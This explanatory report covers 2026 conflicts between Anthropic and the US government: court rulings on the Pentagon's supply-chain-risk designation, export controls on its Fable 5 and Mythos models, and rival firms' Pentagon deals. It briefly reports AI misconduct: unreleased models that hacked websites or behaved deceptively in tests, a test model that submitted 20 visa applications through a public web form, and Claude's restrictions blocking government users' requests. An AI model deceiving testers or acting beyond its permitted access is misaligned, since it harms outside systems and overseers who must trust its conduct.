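Anthropic argued that Trump's order violated the separation of powers because no law authorized it. Lin rejected that claim because the company had not shown that the president clearly lacked constitutional authority to give such an order. Four agencies that had done nothing against Anthropic, including the Federal Reserve Board and the Social Security Administration, won on every claim. Five others, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, won on one claim because they had taken only interim steps.

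Lin set aside the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's contractor ban, and ruled that Anthropic should get a permanent injunction against Trump's order. She declined to delay the injunction, even for a week. But she left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means, so her ruling did not restore the company as a military supplier.

Thayer agreed with her that the words "national security" should not end a court's review. But he thought she had given too little weight to the uncertainty that Anthropic's restrictions created for the military. The D.C. Circuit weighed that uncertainty heavily.

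### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the government from the beginning. In April it declined to suspend the section 4713 designation, reasoning that a suspension could interfere with how the military obtains AI during a war, while Anthropic risked only money. In that order, the judges called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). At the May 19 hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all. Both are Trump appointees, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

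Katsas wrote the majority opinion of September 25, and Rao joined it. He began with how Anthropic restricts Claude. The company blocks certain tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons, and trains the model to follow a written constitution of general principles. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. The majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably doubt that Claude would "perform as needed and intended".

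Under this reasoning, a model that refuses a lawful order because of its training is a problem for a commander, even if the developer intended no sabotage and has no backdoor into the installed copy. The government's concession about access therefore mattered much less here than in California, where it badly damaged the government's case.

The wording of section 4713 also helped the government. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation. The majority read "manipulate" to include restrictions that a developer adds without a bad motive.

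The majority accepted that Hegseth could act first and hear Anthropic afterwards. It held that the Pentagon satisfied the Constitution by notifying the company promptly and then giving it a fair chance to object, and it treated procedural error as harmless. Anthropic asked the Pentagon to reconsider. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket shows that the company had received the Pentagon's decision by June 4, and that the court later combined a second petition with the first.

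The majority rejected the First Amendment claim because the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a term it considered essential. In summarizing this holding, Katsas contrasted the refusal with the company's support for more regulation of AI. Lin had to consider a harder contrast, between the refusal and Anthropic's decision to take the contract dispute to the newspapers. Hegseth could have wanted to punish the company for going to the newspapers even if he was indifferent to its views on AI laws.

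Even on the majority's account, this was an unusual way to change vendors. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, described section 4713 as rarely used and noted that the Pentagon had bypassed its ordinary procurement channels. Unlike a buyer who prefers another product, officials who exclude a supplier under section 4713 must find that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

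### The dissent and the narrower reading of "manipulate"

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. President George H. W. Bush appointed her, so the panel did not divide along party lines. She had also joined the April order that left the designation in force, so it is hard to dismiss her as a reflexive opponent of the Pentagon. She almost certainly argued that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk. The Clearinghouse summary leaves out the "not", but without it her argument would support the majority.

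The words around "manipulate" support a narrower definition. When a list of specific things ends in a general phrase, courts often read the phrase to cover only things of the same kind. A sign that forbids "knives, guns and other dangerous objects" probably doesn't apply to a hot cup of coffee. Sabotage and adding malicious functions are hostile acts, and data extraction in this context suggests theft. On this reading, to "otherwise manipulate" a product means to tamper with it in a similar way, so a developer that tells its customer in advance what a model won't do has not manipulated it.

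The definition also requires that the manipulation be done "so as to" surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate the product's use. That phrase can mean that the manipulation must have one of these purposes. Anthropic's purpose in training Claude not to help build biological weapons was to prevent biological attacks, and any inconvenience to a government user was a side effect.

The majority's reading is grammatically possible, and a defender has good answers to both points. Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one item in the list, so it knew how to require malice and did not do so for manipulation. It also wrote "any person" in 2018, although the 2010 military law used "adversary". "So as to" can describe an effect as easily as a purpose.

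Counting refusal training as manipulation, whatever the motive, is much harder to accept given how many companies it would cover. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so an official could find a supply chain risk in any of them, and the requirement that exclusion be necessary would be almost the only limit on his power. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, warned contractors about this uncertainty in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own statements described a different kind of threat.

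### Where the two rulings conflict

| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Measures under review | Trump's order, the contractor ban and the section 3252 designation | The section 4713 designation |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| View of the record | Thin, and the government abandoned its main technical claim | Ample, because of Claude's restrictions and the dispute over a military operation |
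| Motive | Anthropic's speech | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had it before the penalties | Prompt notice afterwards was enough |
| Procedural errors | Not harmless | Harmless |
| Result | Anthropic won on nearly everything | The designation stands |

The rulings on the two statutes can both be right. Section 3252 requires an adversary and section 4713 doesn't, so a company could fall under section 4713 alone. The courts also don't directly contradict each other about access to installed models, because the majority's theory didn't depend on such access.

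The two rulings do conflict over motive. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, evidently for the same reasons, so he can hardly have been punishing speech with one and enforcing a contract policy with the other. The courts disagree partly because they were reviewing different measures. Lin was also reviewing Trump's order and the contractor ban, whose breadth is some of the best evidence of punishment. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only an exclusion from military systems, which is far easier to explain as a response to the refusal.

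The evidence supports a mixed answer. The refusal is enough to explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems, and the Pentagon would probably have done so even if Amodei had never given an interview. But the refusal doesn't explain the measures that reached civilian agencies and private business. Officials' anger at the company's public stance and a wish to frighten other vendors explain those measures better. Neither court had to separate the two motives.

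The courts also disagree about the disputed military operation. The D.C. Circuit saw it as a reason to doubt that Claude would work when needed. In Lin's account of what appears to be the same episode, one executive asked a question and Amodei cleared it up before the ban. If she is right, the Pentagon no longer had reason for the doubt that the D.C. Circuit majority relied on.

The conflict over notice is narrower, because Hegseth had invoked section 4713's exception for urgent cases. But Lin found no urgency in the section 3252 case, and it is hard to see what had become urgent by March 3, when Hegseth was willing to keep Claude in military systems for another six months.

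The Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its technology purchases and bar contractors from using Claude in that work. Anthropic lost on these restrictions, the part of the case that most resembles a purchasing decision. It defeated the restrictions that least resemble a purchasing decision, so contractors may use Claude for unrelated business and civilian agencies may buy it.

### The rehearing petition

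On October 13, Anthropic asked the three judges to reconsider, or else all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (en banc). It argued that the majority had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the panel's decision conflicted with earlier Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit rulings. It warned that other companies could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

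The conflict with precedent may be the more promising argument. Courts of appeals rarely rehear a case just because a panel may have made a mistake, but they are more willing to when two of their own decisions conflict. The Hesai ruling required notice before a damaging label, and the Anthropic ruling came five weeks later. The government can reply that Hesai's case did not involve section 4713 and its exception for urgency.

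The court had not decided the petition by late November. A decision to rehear the case would not by itself lift the designation, since the full court would still have to suspend it or rule against it.

In California, the government had already appealed Lin's temporary March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, and both sides then asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling. An appeal of her final decision would also go to the Ninth Circuit. If that court agreed with her about motive while the D.C. Circuit kept its ruling, the Supreme Court would have a stronger reason to take the dispute.

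## Why did the government restrict Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, and why did relations then improve?

While Anthropic was suing the Pentagon in spring 2026, other parts of the government started working with the company again. The main reason was Mythos, a Claude model that Anthropic considered too good at hacking to release to the public. Anthropic let only selected organizations use it, through a cyber defense program called Project Glasswing.

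Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the administration's response to Mythos, largely because attackers who got hold of such a model could threaten the financial system. He worked with Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, to bring Anthropic back into talks, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) dates this cooperation from about the third week of April. The cooperation involved the Treasury, the Commerce Department, the national cyber director, the White House science office and several security agencies.

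The talks contributed to an executive order that Trump signed on June 2. Under the order, developers could choose to show the government their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. The order also ruled out any mandatory license for releasing a model.

Relations were still fragile around the end of May, when the White House threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that a foreign organization with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A person close to Anthropic gave a different account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), saying the customer was a global telecom company and that Anthropic had cut off its access without any such threat.

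### From a phone call to a shutdown

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Researchers at Amazon soon found a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and its main cloud provider, but also a competitor. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about every developer's frontier models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon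 and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday, June 12. An official said the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no details.

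Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, acting on Trump's instructions, then sent a letter that reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a license. The ban included foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

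A US official told Axios that when Amodei called Lutnick to say the export-control letter would force Anthropic to take the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

### The legal power behind the letter

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a license for a particular export. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It had never been known to use one against a particular AI model.

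The letter cited the department's power to place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It also cited the power to require a license when a product might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identified two new legal claims in the Commerce Department's letter, that a model is itself a controlled item and that letting someone use it over the internet counts as exporting it. Neither claim fit easily with existing export rules. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend the department's authority to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought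 it lacked that authority.

The Harvard Law Review found it odd that Commerce had used a rule about military intelligence in a defined set of countries to restrict every foreign national. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), whether other models had the same capability and whether the department had judged them by the same standard.

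Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and didn't need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

### A security response or another penalty?

Officials had some reason for alarm. Anthropic had repeatedly said that models of this class were too dangerous for the public, and it presented Fable 5 as safe because of its safeguards. A flaw in those safeguards would matter more than the same flaw in a weaker model's. An administration official told Axios that rival models were not a national security threat because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. Fear of unauthorized Chinese access also reportedly contributed (Nolan, 2026, *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*).

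There is much less evidence that this particular weakness was serious. Anthropic found in tests that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the results in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an interest in that finding, but outside experts were also skeptical. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

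Kessler told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had evaluated the risks itself. If officials did a new evaluation before sending the letter, they had about a day to do it. They could draw on the work government testers had done on Fable 5's safeguards before its release. But a source close to Anthropic said the government had known the release date and had not objected.

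The case that the restriction was a penalty rests mostly on what officials told reporters. "They screwed us," one said of Anthropic. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the shutdown would never have happened if the company had taken the report seriously and moved to fix or pause the model. Another thought the solution might be a change of attitude that left everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy". These remarks suggest that Anthropic's manner mattered at least as much as the flaw. Still, a regulator concerned only with safety would also be harsher on a company that dismissed a report of a flaw than on one that paused its product to investigate.

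Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic's Models Are Offline* (2026) blamed the restrictions on Trump's old grudge against Chris Krebs, a former official he fired in 2020. Officials had complained that Anthropic enlisted a cybersecurity expert they considered a "radical Democrat", and that Krebs then praised her. But by Axios's account this happened after the models went offline, so it could have prolonged the controls but not caused them.

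A White House official said the fight with the Pentagon was "completely unrelated" to the controls. That is too strong, since Herrera and Nolan found that the fight had deepened hostility to Anthropic among Trump's technology officials. But if the government had imposed the controls as a second attempt to win that fight, it would probably have demanded the any-lawful-use term in exchange for lifting them, and nothing on the public record shows that it did.

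The most likely explanation is that officials acted on a report they had barely had time to assess, and that they did not trust Anthropic enough to accept its reassurances. Evans (2026), in *5 July 2026*, a technology newsletter, also thought that both the security issues and the culture clash were real.

### How the government treated OpenAI's rival model

The best comparison is GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI announced on June 26. According to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), OpenAI described it as "competitive with" Mythos on an important cybersecurity test, though it appeared to lag slightly behind Mythos 5.

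| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the government stepped in | Three days after public release | Three days after limited release | Before release |
| Method | License requirement backed by penalties | License requirement backed by penalties | Request |
| Access during the restrictions | Nobody | Nobody until June 26, then about 100 companies and agencies | About 20 approved organizations |
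| General release | July 1 | None; approved organizations only | July 9 |

The figures for approved users come from *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI shared the names of proposed customers with the government, and officials gave feedback. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates frontier models, tested GPT-5.6 while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions.

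The government treated OpenAI more gently, but OpenAI's model wasn't yet public, so officials could get what they wanted by asking for a delay. A similar request to Anthropic before June 9 would have disrupted far fewer people than the recall did. OpenAI had also just seen the government force Anthropic's models offline, which made refusal look risky. A White House official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on July 8, that "no such permission is required or granted" for a release. But Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

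The limits on GPT-5.6 are good evidence that officials were worried about this whole class of models, but weaker evidence that the government treated OpenAI and Anthropic equally. GPT-5.5 stayed on the market even though, according to Anthropic's tests, it could do everything described in Amazon's report.

Neither company liked the process. OpenAI said government control of access should not become the "long-term default". Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to set out a fair and transparent procedure for doing so.

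### What Anthropic conceded

Within two days of the shutdown, Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to show that it had already resolved the problem, but CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) judged the first changes inadequate. Anthropic then trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

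Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on June 26, letting approved organizations and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5. Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models. His letter listed three commitments by Anthropic:

- to look for security risks and deal with them
- to work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models
- to tell the government about malicious activity

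Anthropic published a more detailed list of commitments. It promised the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to assign staff to work alongside government testers, set aside computing power for the testers, and send officials its reports on malicious users before publication. Some of this continued existing practice, since the government had been testing Anthropic's models before release for nearly two years.

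Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back if "circumstances change" or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane pointed out that the letter set no criteria for doing so and gave the company no right to a hearing or appeal, and that the exact terms of the commitments remained secret.

Anthropic made concessions on how it releases models, but not on the issues that had led to the Pentagon's ban. The published commitments don't affect its prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company also did not drop its lawsuits, and when it announced the return of Fable 5, it again asked for strong regulation of all frontier developers.

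Anthropic also changed how it dealt with officials. Tom Brown, a co-founder with the technical knowledge to explain the models' behavior in detail, took a larger part in the talks. Lutnick addressed the June 30 letter to him instead of Amodei. One source told Axios that Brown never replaced Amodei, who met Trump during the G7 summit in France in mid-June.

### Why relations improved

Trump's view changed before Anthropic satisfied the technical reviewers. In an interview published on June 19, Axios (2026) asked him whether he considered the company or its chief executive, Amodei, a national security threat. "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe," he answered. He said Amodei was "nice" and "smart" and had responded quickly and responsibly. Fable 5 stayed offline for another 12 days, so Trump was evidently judging the company's conduct and not the finished repair. But he declined to rule out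 using the Defense Production Act against Anthropic.

When asked on September 1 whether he trusted Amodei, Lutnick replied, "We trust Anthropic. They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side" (Curi 2026, *Lutnick*). The next day he introduced Brown to ministers at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, where Brown praised a Trump post supporting data centers.

The improvement in relations did not extend to the Pentagon. Emil Michael announced, apparently on September 3, that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the department and its contractors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. The designation under section 4713 was still in force.

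Lutnick's words are the best evidence that relations improved because Anthropic conformed. A US official similarly said Anthropic had come to understand that it needed to be on the government's side. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic has bucked the rules of Trump's Washington. It's cost them*, observed that the company had not courted Trump or hired a "Trump whisperer" as other technology companies had. Brown's praise for Trump's post was a small step toward courting him.

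But relations began to improve in April, when Anthropic was in court against the government and had offered no known concession, so conformity can't explain the timing. The usefulness of Anthropic's models explains it better. In March, insiders told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that the company's AI was "vastly better for warfare" than anything else on the market and that rivals might need months to come close. Mythos then gave officials outside the Pentagon their own reasons to deal with Anthropic, because they needed to prepare for attacks by models like it and wanted American organizations to use it for defense. Trump told Axios he did not want to shut Anthropic down, because the US was beating China in AI.

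Differences among officials explain why the reconciliation was only partial. Bessent and Wiles brought Anthropic back into talks, and Lutnick, who had imposed the export controls, later helped calm the dispute. But Hegseth and Michael had publicly committed to the view that a company with Anthropic's limits on the use of its models could not be a military supplier. Reversing that view would have undercut their policy on any-lawful-use terms and weakened the government's case in court.

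Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on June 27, reported that the Pentagon and the NSA, which is part of it, still had to approve Fable 5's return. Both evidently did so within days. The Pentagon therefore accepted that the public could safely use a Claude model while it maintained that Claude was too risky for its own contractors' work. These positions are compatible, because a model may be safe from misuse by hackers and still refuse a commander's request. But they show that the designation had little to do with the danger that worried officials in June.

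Mythos gave the government a reason to talk to Anthropic, and the company's cooperation over security ended the June crisis. But Anthropic still did not accept the Pentagon's terms, and the Pentagon did not withdraw them.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the remaining designation in late September 2026, and a month later the GSA expanded its discounted Claude agreement for other agencies. Meanwhile, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating both Anthropic and OpenAI. By early December, civilian agencies could buy Claude, but the Pentagon still excluded it.

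## Were the companies that accepted the government's terms protected?

While the Pentagon was excluding Anthropic, it signed agreements with most of the company's competitors. OpenAI's agreement is the most useful for comparison because OpenAI published part of the wording. OpenAI said it had kept both of the limits that Anthropic lost its Pentagon business over, and added a third.

### What OpenAI agreed to

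On February 27, 2026, the day Trump and Hegseth announced the penalties against Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon reached an agreement covering the use of OpenAI's models on classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), posted the next day, sets out three "red lines" against using the company's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as scoring citizens for "social credit".

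The published contract language starts with what Hegseth had demanded in January, permission to use the system "for all lawful purposes". The limits come after that and mostly refer to existing rules:

- The system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.
- It will not make other high-stakes decisions where those same rules require a human to approve them.
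- The Pentagon will not use it for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" the Fourth Amendment and several surveillance laws and directives.
- The Pentagon will not use it for domestic law enforcement, except as the law permits.

The weapons clause forbids only what some other rule already forbids. The most important is Directive 3000.09, a 2023 Pentagon policy requiring that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not ban weapons that choose their own targets. No American law bans the military from using them either, as Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat, pointed out in a July letter to Hegseth. If the Pentagon approved such a weapon under the directive, the clause would not stop it from using OpenAI's model in the weapon, whereas Anthropic's prohibition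 would have ruled out using Claude.

OpenAI argues that the contract locks in the rules as they stood in February, so the Pentagon could not escape the limits by loosening its policy. The published text only partly supports this, because it cites the directive by date in a sentence about testing but gives no date in the sentence about human control.

### The surveillance amendment

The deal drew heavy criticism, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the rushed announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". On March 2, OpenAI announced that the two sides had added language barring the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon understands this to rule out deliberate tracking with commercially purchased personal data. It also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services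 without a new agreement.

The amendment was a real concession. The military can lawfully buy large commercial datasets that contain Americans' personal information, the kind of legal gap that Amodei had worried about. The February wording left that gap open, and the amendment closes most of it. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still do not rule out data about Americans that the military picks up while pursuing someone else, and Warren asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon's AI agreements allow that. The new language also begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could argue that it adds nothing to existing law.

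Three days after Hegseth announced the penalties against Anthropic, the Pentagon had accepted a surveillance limit from OpenAI that was close to the one Anthropic wanted.

### Who has more control over the model?

OpenAI also kept more technical control than Anthropic ever had. It retains "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters and other protections around a model. The models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones. OpenAI can update the classifiers that detect forbidden uses, and its engineers with security clearances work alongside the government. The company says these arrangements let it check for itself that nobody crosses its red lines. Anthropic could not see the prompts once a contractor had installed Claude Gov.

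This arrangement is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's security case. OpenAI, by its own description, has the access to a working model that Michael feared Anthropic would abuse. Its filters could also block government users' requests. Claude's restrictions had done so, and the D.C. Circuit later counted that against Anthropic. An official might answer that he trusts OpenAI not to abuse its access. Buyers can legitimately care about trust, but if so, the designation depended more on officials' opinion of Anthropic than on what the company could do to a deployed model.

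OpenAI relies too heavily on the cloud restriction when it argues that its models can't power autonomous weapons. It reasons that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model on board, but a drone with a working data link could receive its targets from a model in a data center. Enemies jam such links, so the restriction has some practical value, though less than a ban.

Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official, defended the administration's consistency. According to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*, he said that OpenAI and xAI had both accepted a "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected", which combined references to existing law with agreed safety mechanisms. If he meant the February wording, Anthropic turned down a weaker surveillance limit than the one OpenAI obtained by the following Monday. OpenAI said it did not know why Anthropic could not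 reach the same deal. It had asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every developer and told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms differ in substance on weapons, but after March 2 they differ much less on surveillance. Hegseth seems to have cared most that OpenAI granted every lawful use first and then described its limits as applications of the law, whereas Anthropic asked for exceptions to lawful use. He had publicly ruled out any veto for vendors, and he could sign a contract like OpenAI's without contradicting himself.

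### Google and the agreements of May 2026

Google signed a deal with the Pentagon in late April. The contract allows the government to use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. The details come from a report in The Information, a technology news site, which Reuters could not verify. According to that report, both sides agreed in the contract that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The contract also denies Google any right to veto lawful operational decisions, and requires the company to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

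Google therefore gave up the control that OpenAI says it kept. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) quotes Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind research scientist, criticizing his employer for relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Both OpenAI and Google publicly claim Anthropic's two red lines as their own, so that claim alone is weak evidence of what a contract prevents.

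Google had also recently turned down military work. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reports that in February, after an internal ethics review, the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon prize competition to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. The Pentagon still signed the classified agreement with Google two months later. It apparently tolerates a company that declines a particular project, but Hegseth would not accept one that sold him a general-purpose model and prohibited some lawful uses of it.

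On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on its secret and most highly classified networks. They were SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The announcement, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, praised developers that "enable the full and effective use of their capabilities", almost certainly a reference to Anthropic, which was not on the list. Michael told CNBC that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner" and that one partner had not wanted to work on the department's terms.

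The deals may at first have amounted to less than the announcement suggested. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that some of the companies were still finalizing their contracts, and the Pentagon did not disclose how much it would pay, if anything. Reflection, a startup backed by Nvidia, had not publicly released a model. Warren requested the full text of all eight agreements and asked whether any company had received narrower terms than the Pentagon offered Anthropic. She also cited a report that officials hoped the deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections.

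### The companies compared

| Company | Position on the Pentagon's terms | What it received in 2026 | Federal action it faced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refused any lawful use without two exceptions | An expanded civilian sales agreement, but no new Pentagon contract | Government-wide ban, contractor ban, two designations, export controls, FTC subpoena |
| OpenAI | Accepted all lawful purposes, with stated limits and its own filters | Classified agreements in February and May | Request to delay GPT-5.6, FTC subpoena |
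| Google | Accepted any lawful purpose and reportedly agreed to adjust its filters | Classified agreements in April and May | Two antitrust cases, FTC chatbot inquiry |
| xAI | Accepted the same compromise as OpenAI, according to Lewin | Classified agreements in February and May, and the Justice Department's help against a Colorado law | FTC chatbot inquiry, Trump's 2025 threat to Musk's contracts |
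| Microsoft | Accepted lawful operational use | Classified agreement in May | FTC antitrust investigation |

Every company in the table had some trouble with the federal government, but Anthropic was the only one the government tried to cut off from its other customers.

### Investigations of companies that had signed

The FTC opened an inquiry in September 2025 into how chatbots affect children and teenagers. It demanded information from OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet, xAI, Meta and others, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025). Anthropic was not on the list, although Sacks would accuse it of fear-mongering a month later. It was probably left out because it requires its users to be adults, and the inquiry was about minors.

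A second investigation began in the summer of 2026. An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed both OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The demands went out on October 14 and ran to more than 50 pages each (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). They covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and followed a series of incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. By then OpenAI had been a Pentagon supplier on the government's terms for seven months, but it received the same kind of subpoena as Anthropic, which the Pentagon had blacklisted.

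On October 26, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The same day, Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors, with a stock market filing that warned of "disproportionate regulatory action". Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, wrote that the agency's focus on Anthropic appeared to confirm the warning. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because the spokesperson also said that people at other AI companies had received such demands. But the agency named only Anthropic, and did so on an especially bad day for the company. If the others include OpenAI's executives, there will be little difference between how the FTC treated the two companies.

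In Anthropic's worst incident that fall, a model it was testing submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form. Anthropic told the State Department in October, and officials called this "fraudulent" use of government systems. But according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force co-chaired by FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, responded by requiring all AI companies to report and fix such incidents. Officials had a much better excuse to punish Anthropic alone than they'd had in February, but they didn't use it that way.

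Google's legal problems are older and larger. The Justice Department sued it over its search business in 2020, during Trump's first term, and over its advertising technology in 2023, under Biden. Judges ruled against Google in both cases. Trump's second administration continued both cases instead of settling, and asked the courts to make Google sell its Chrome browser and its advertising exchange. A judge refused to order the sale of Chrome, and the government appealed in February 2026, about three months before the Pentagon announced its agreement with Google. The Justice Department did drop a demand that Google sell its AI investments. That also helped Anthropic, which Google partly owns and which had asked for the change.

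Microsoft's case provides less evidence. The FTC began a broad investigation under Lina Khan, Biden's appointee, into matters including how Microsoft bundles its Office and security software with its cloud services (TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #FTC* collects the early coverage). The agency continued the investigation in 2025 after Trump's appointees took over.

Most of these actions concern conduct unrelated to the Pentagon's terms. Accepting an any-lawful-use term does not protect a company from government action over its search contracts, and it would be alarming if it did.

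### Trump's threat to Elon Musk

Musk had strong reason to expect protection. He spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump in 2024 and then led the administration's cost-cutting effort. In June 2025, after leaving that role, he called Trump's tax and spending bill a "disgusting abomination". On June 5, Trump wrote that the easiest way to save billions of dollars was to "terminate Elon's Governmental Subsidies and Contracts".

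Musk replied that SpaceX would retire the Dragon capsule, which NASA used to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, but withdrew the threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal later reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most of them too important to the Pentagon and NASA to cancel. In late July Trump denied that he wanted to destroy Musk's companies. xAI received its first Pentagon agreement less than six weeks after the threat, and the two men had reconciled by the end of the year.

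Trump's June 2025 dispute with Musk wasn't about AI models, so it can't show whether accepting the Pentagon's terms protects a developer. It does show that Trump was willing to threaten an ally's contracts over criticism of a bill. That makes it more believable that officials' anger at Anthropic's public statements affected how they treated the company. Trump carried out his threats against Anthropic but not those against Musk. The simplest explanation is that the government could replace Claude sooner than it could replace SpaceX's rockets.

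### Benefits that reached every developer

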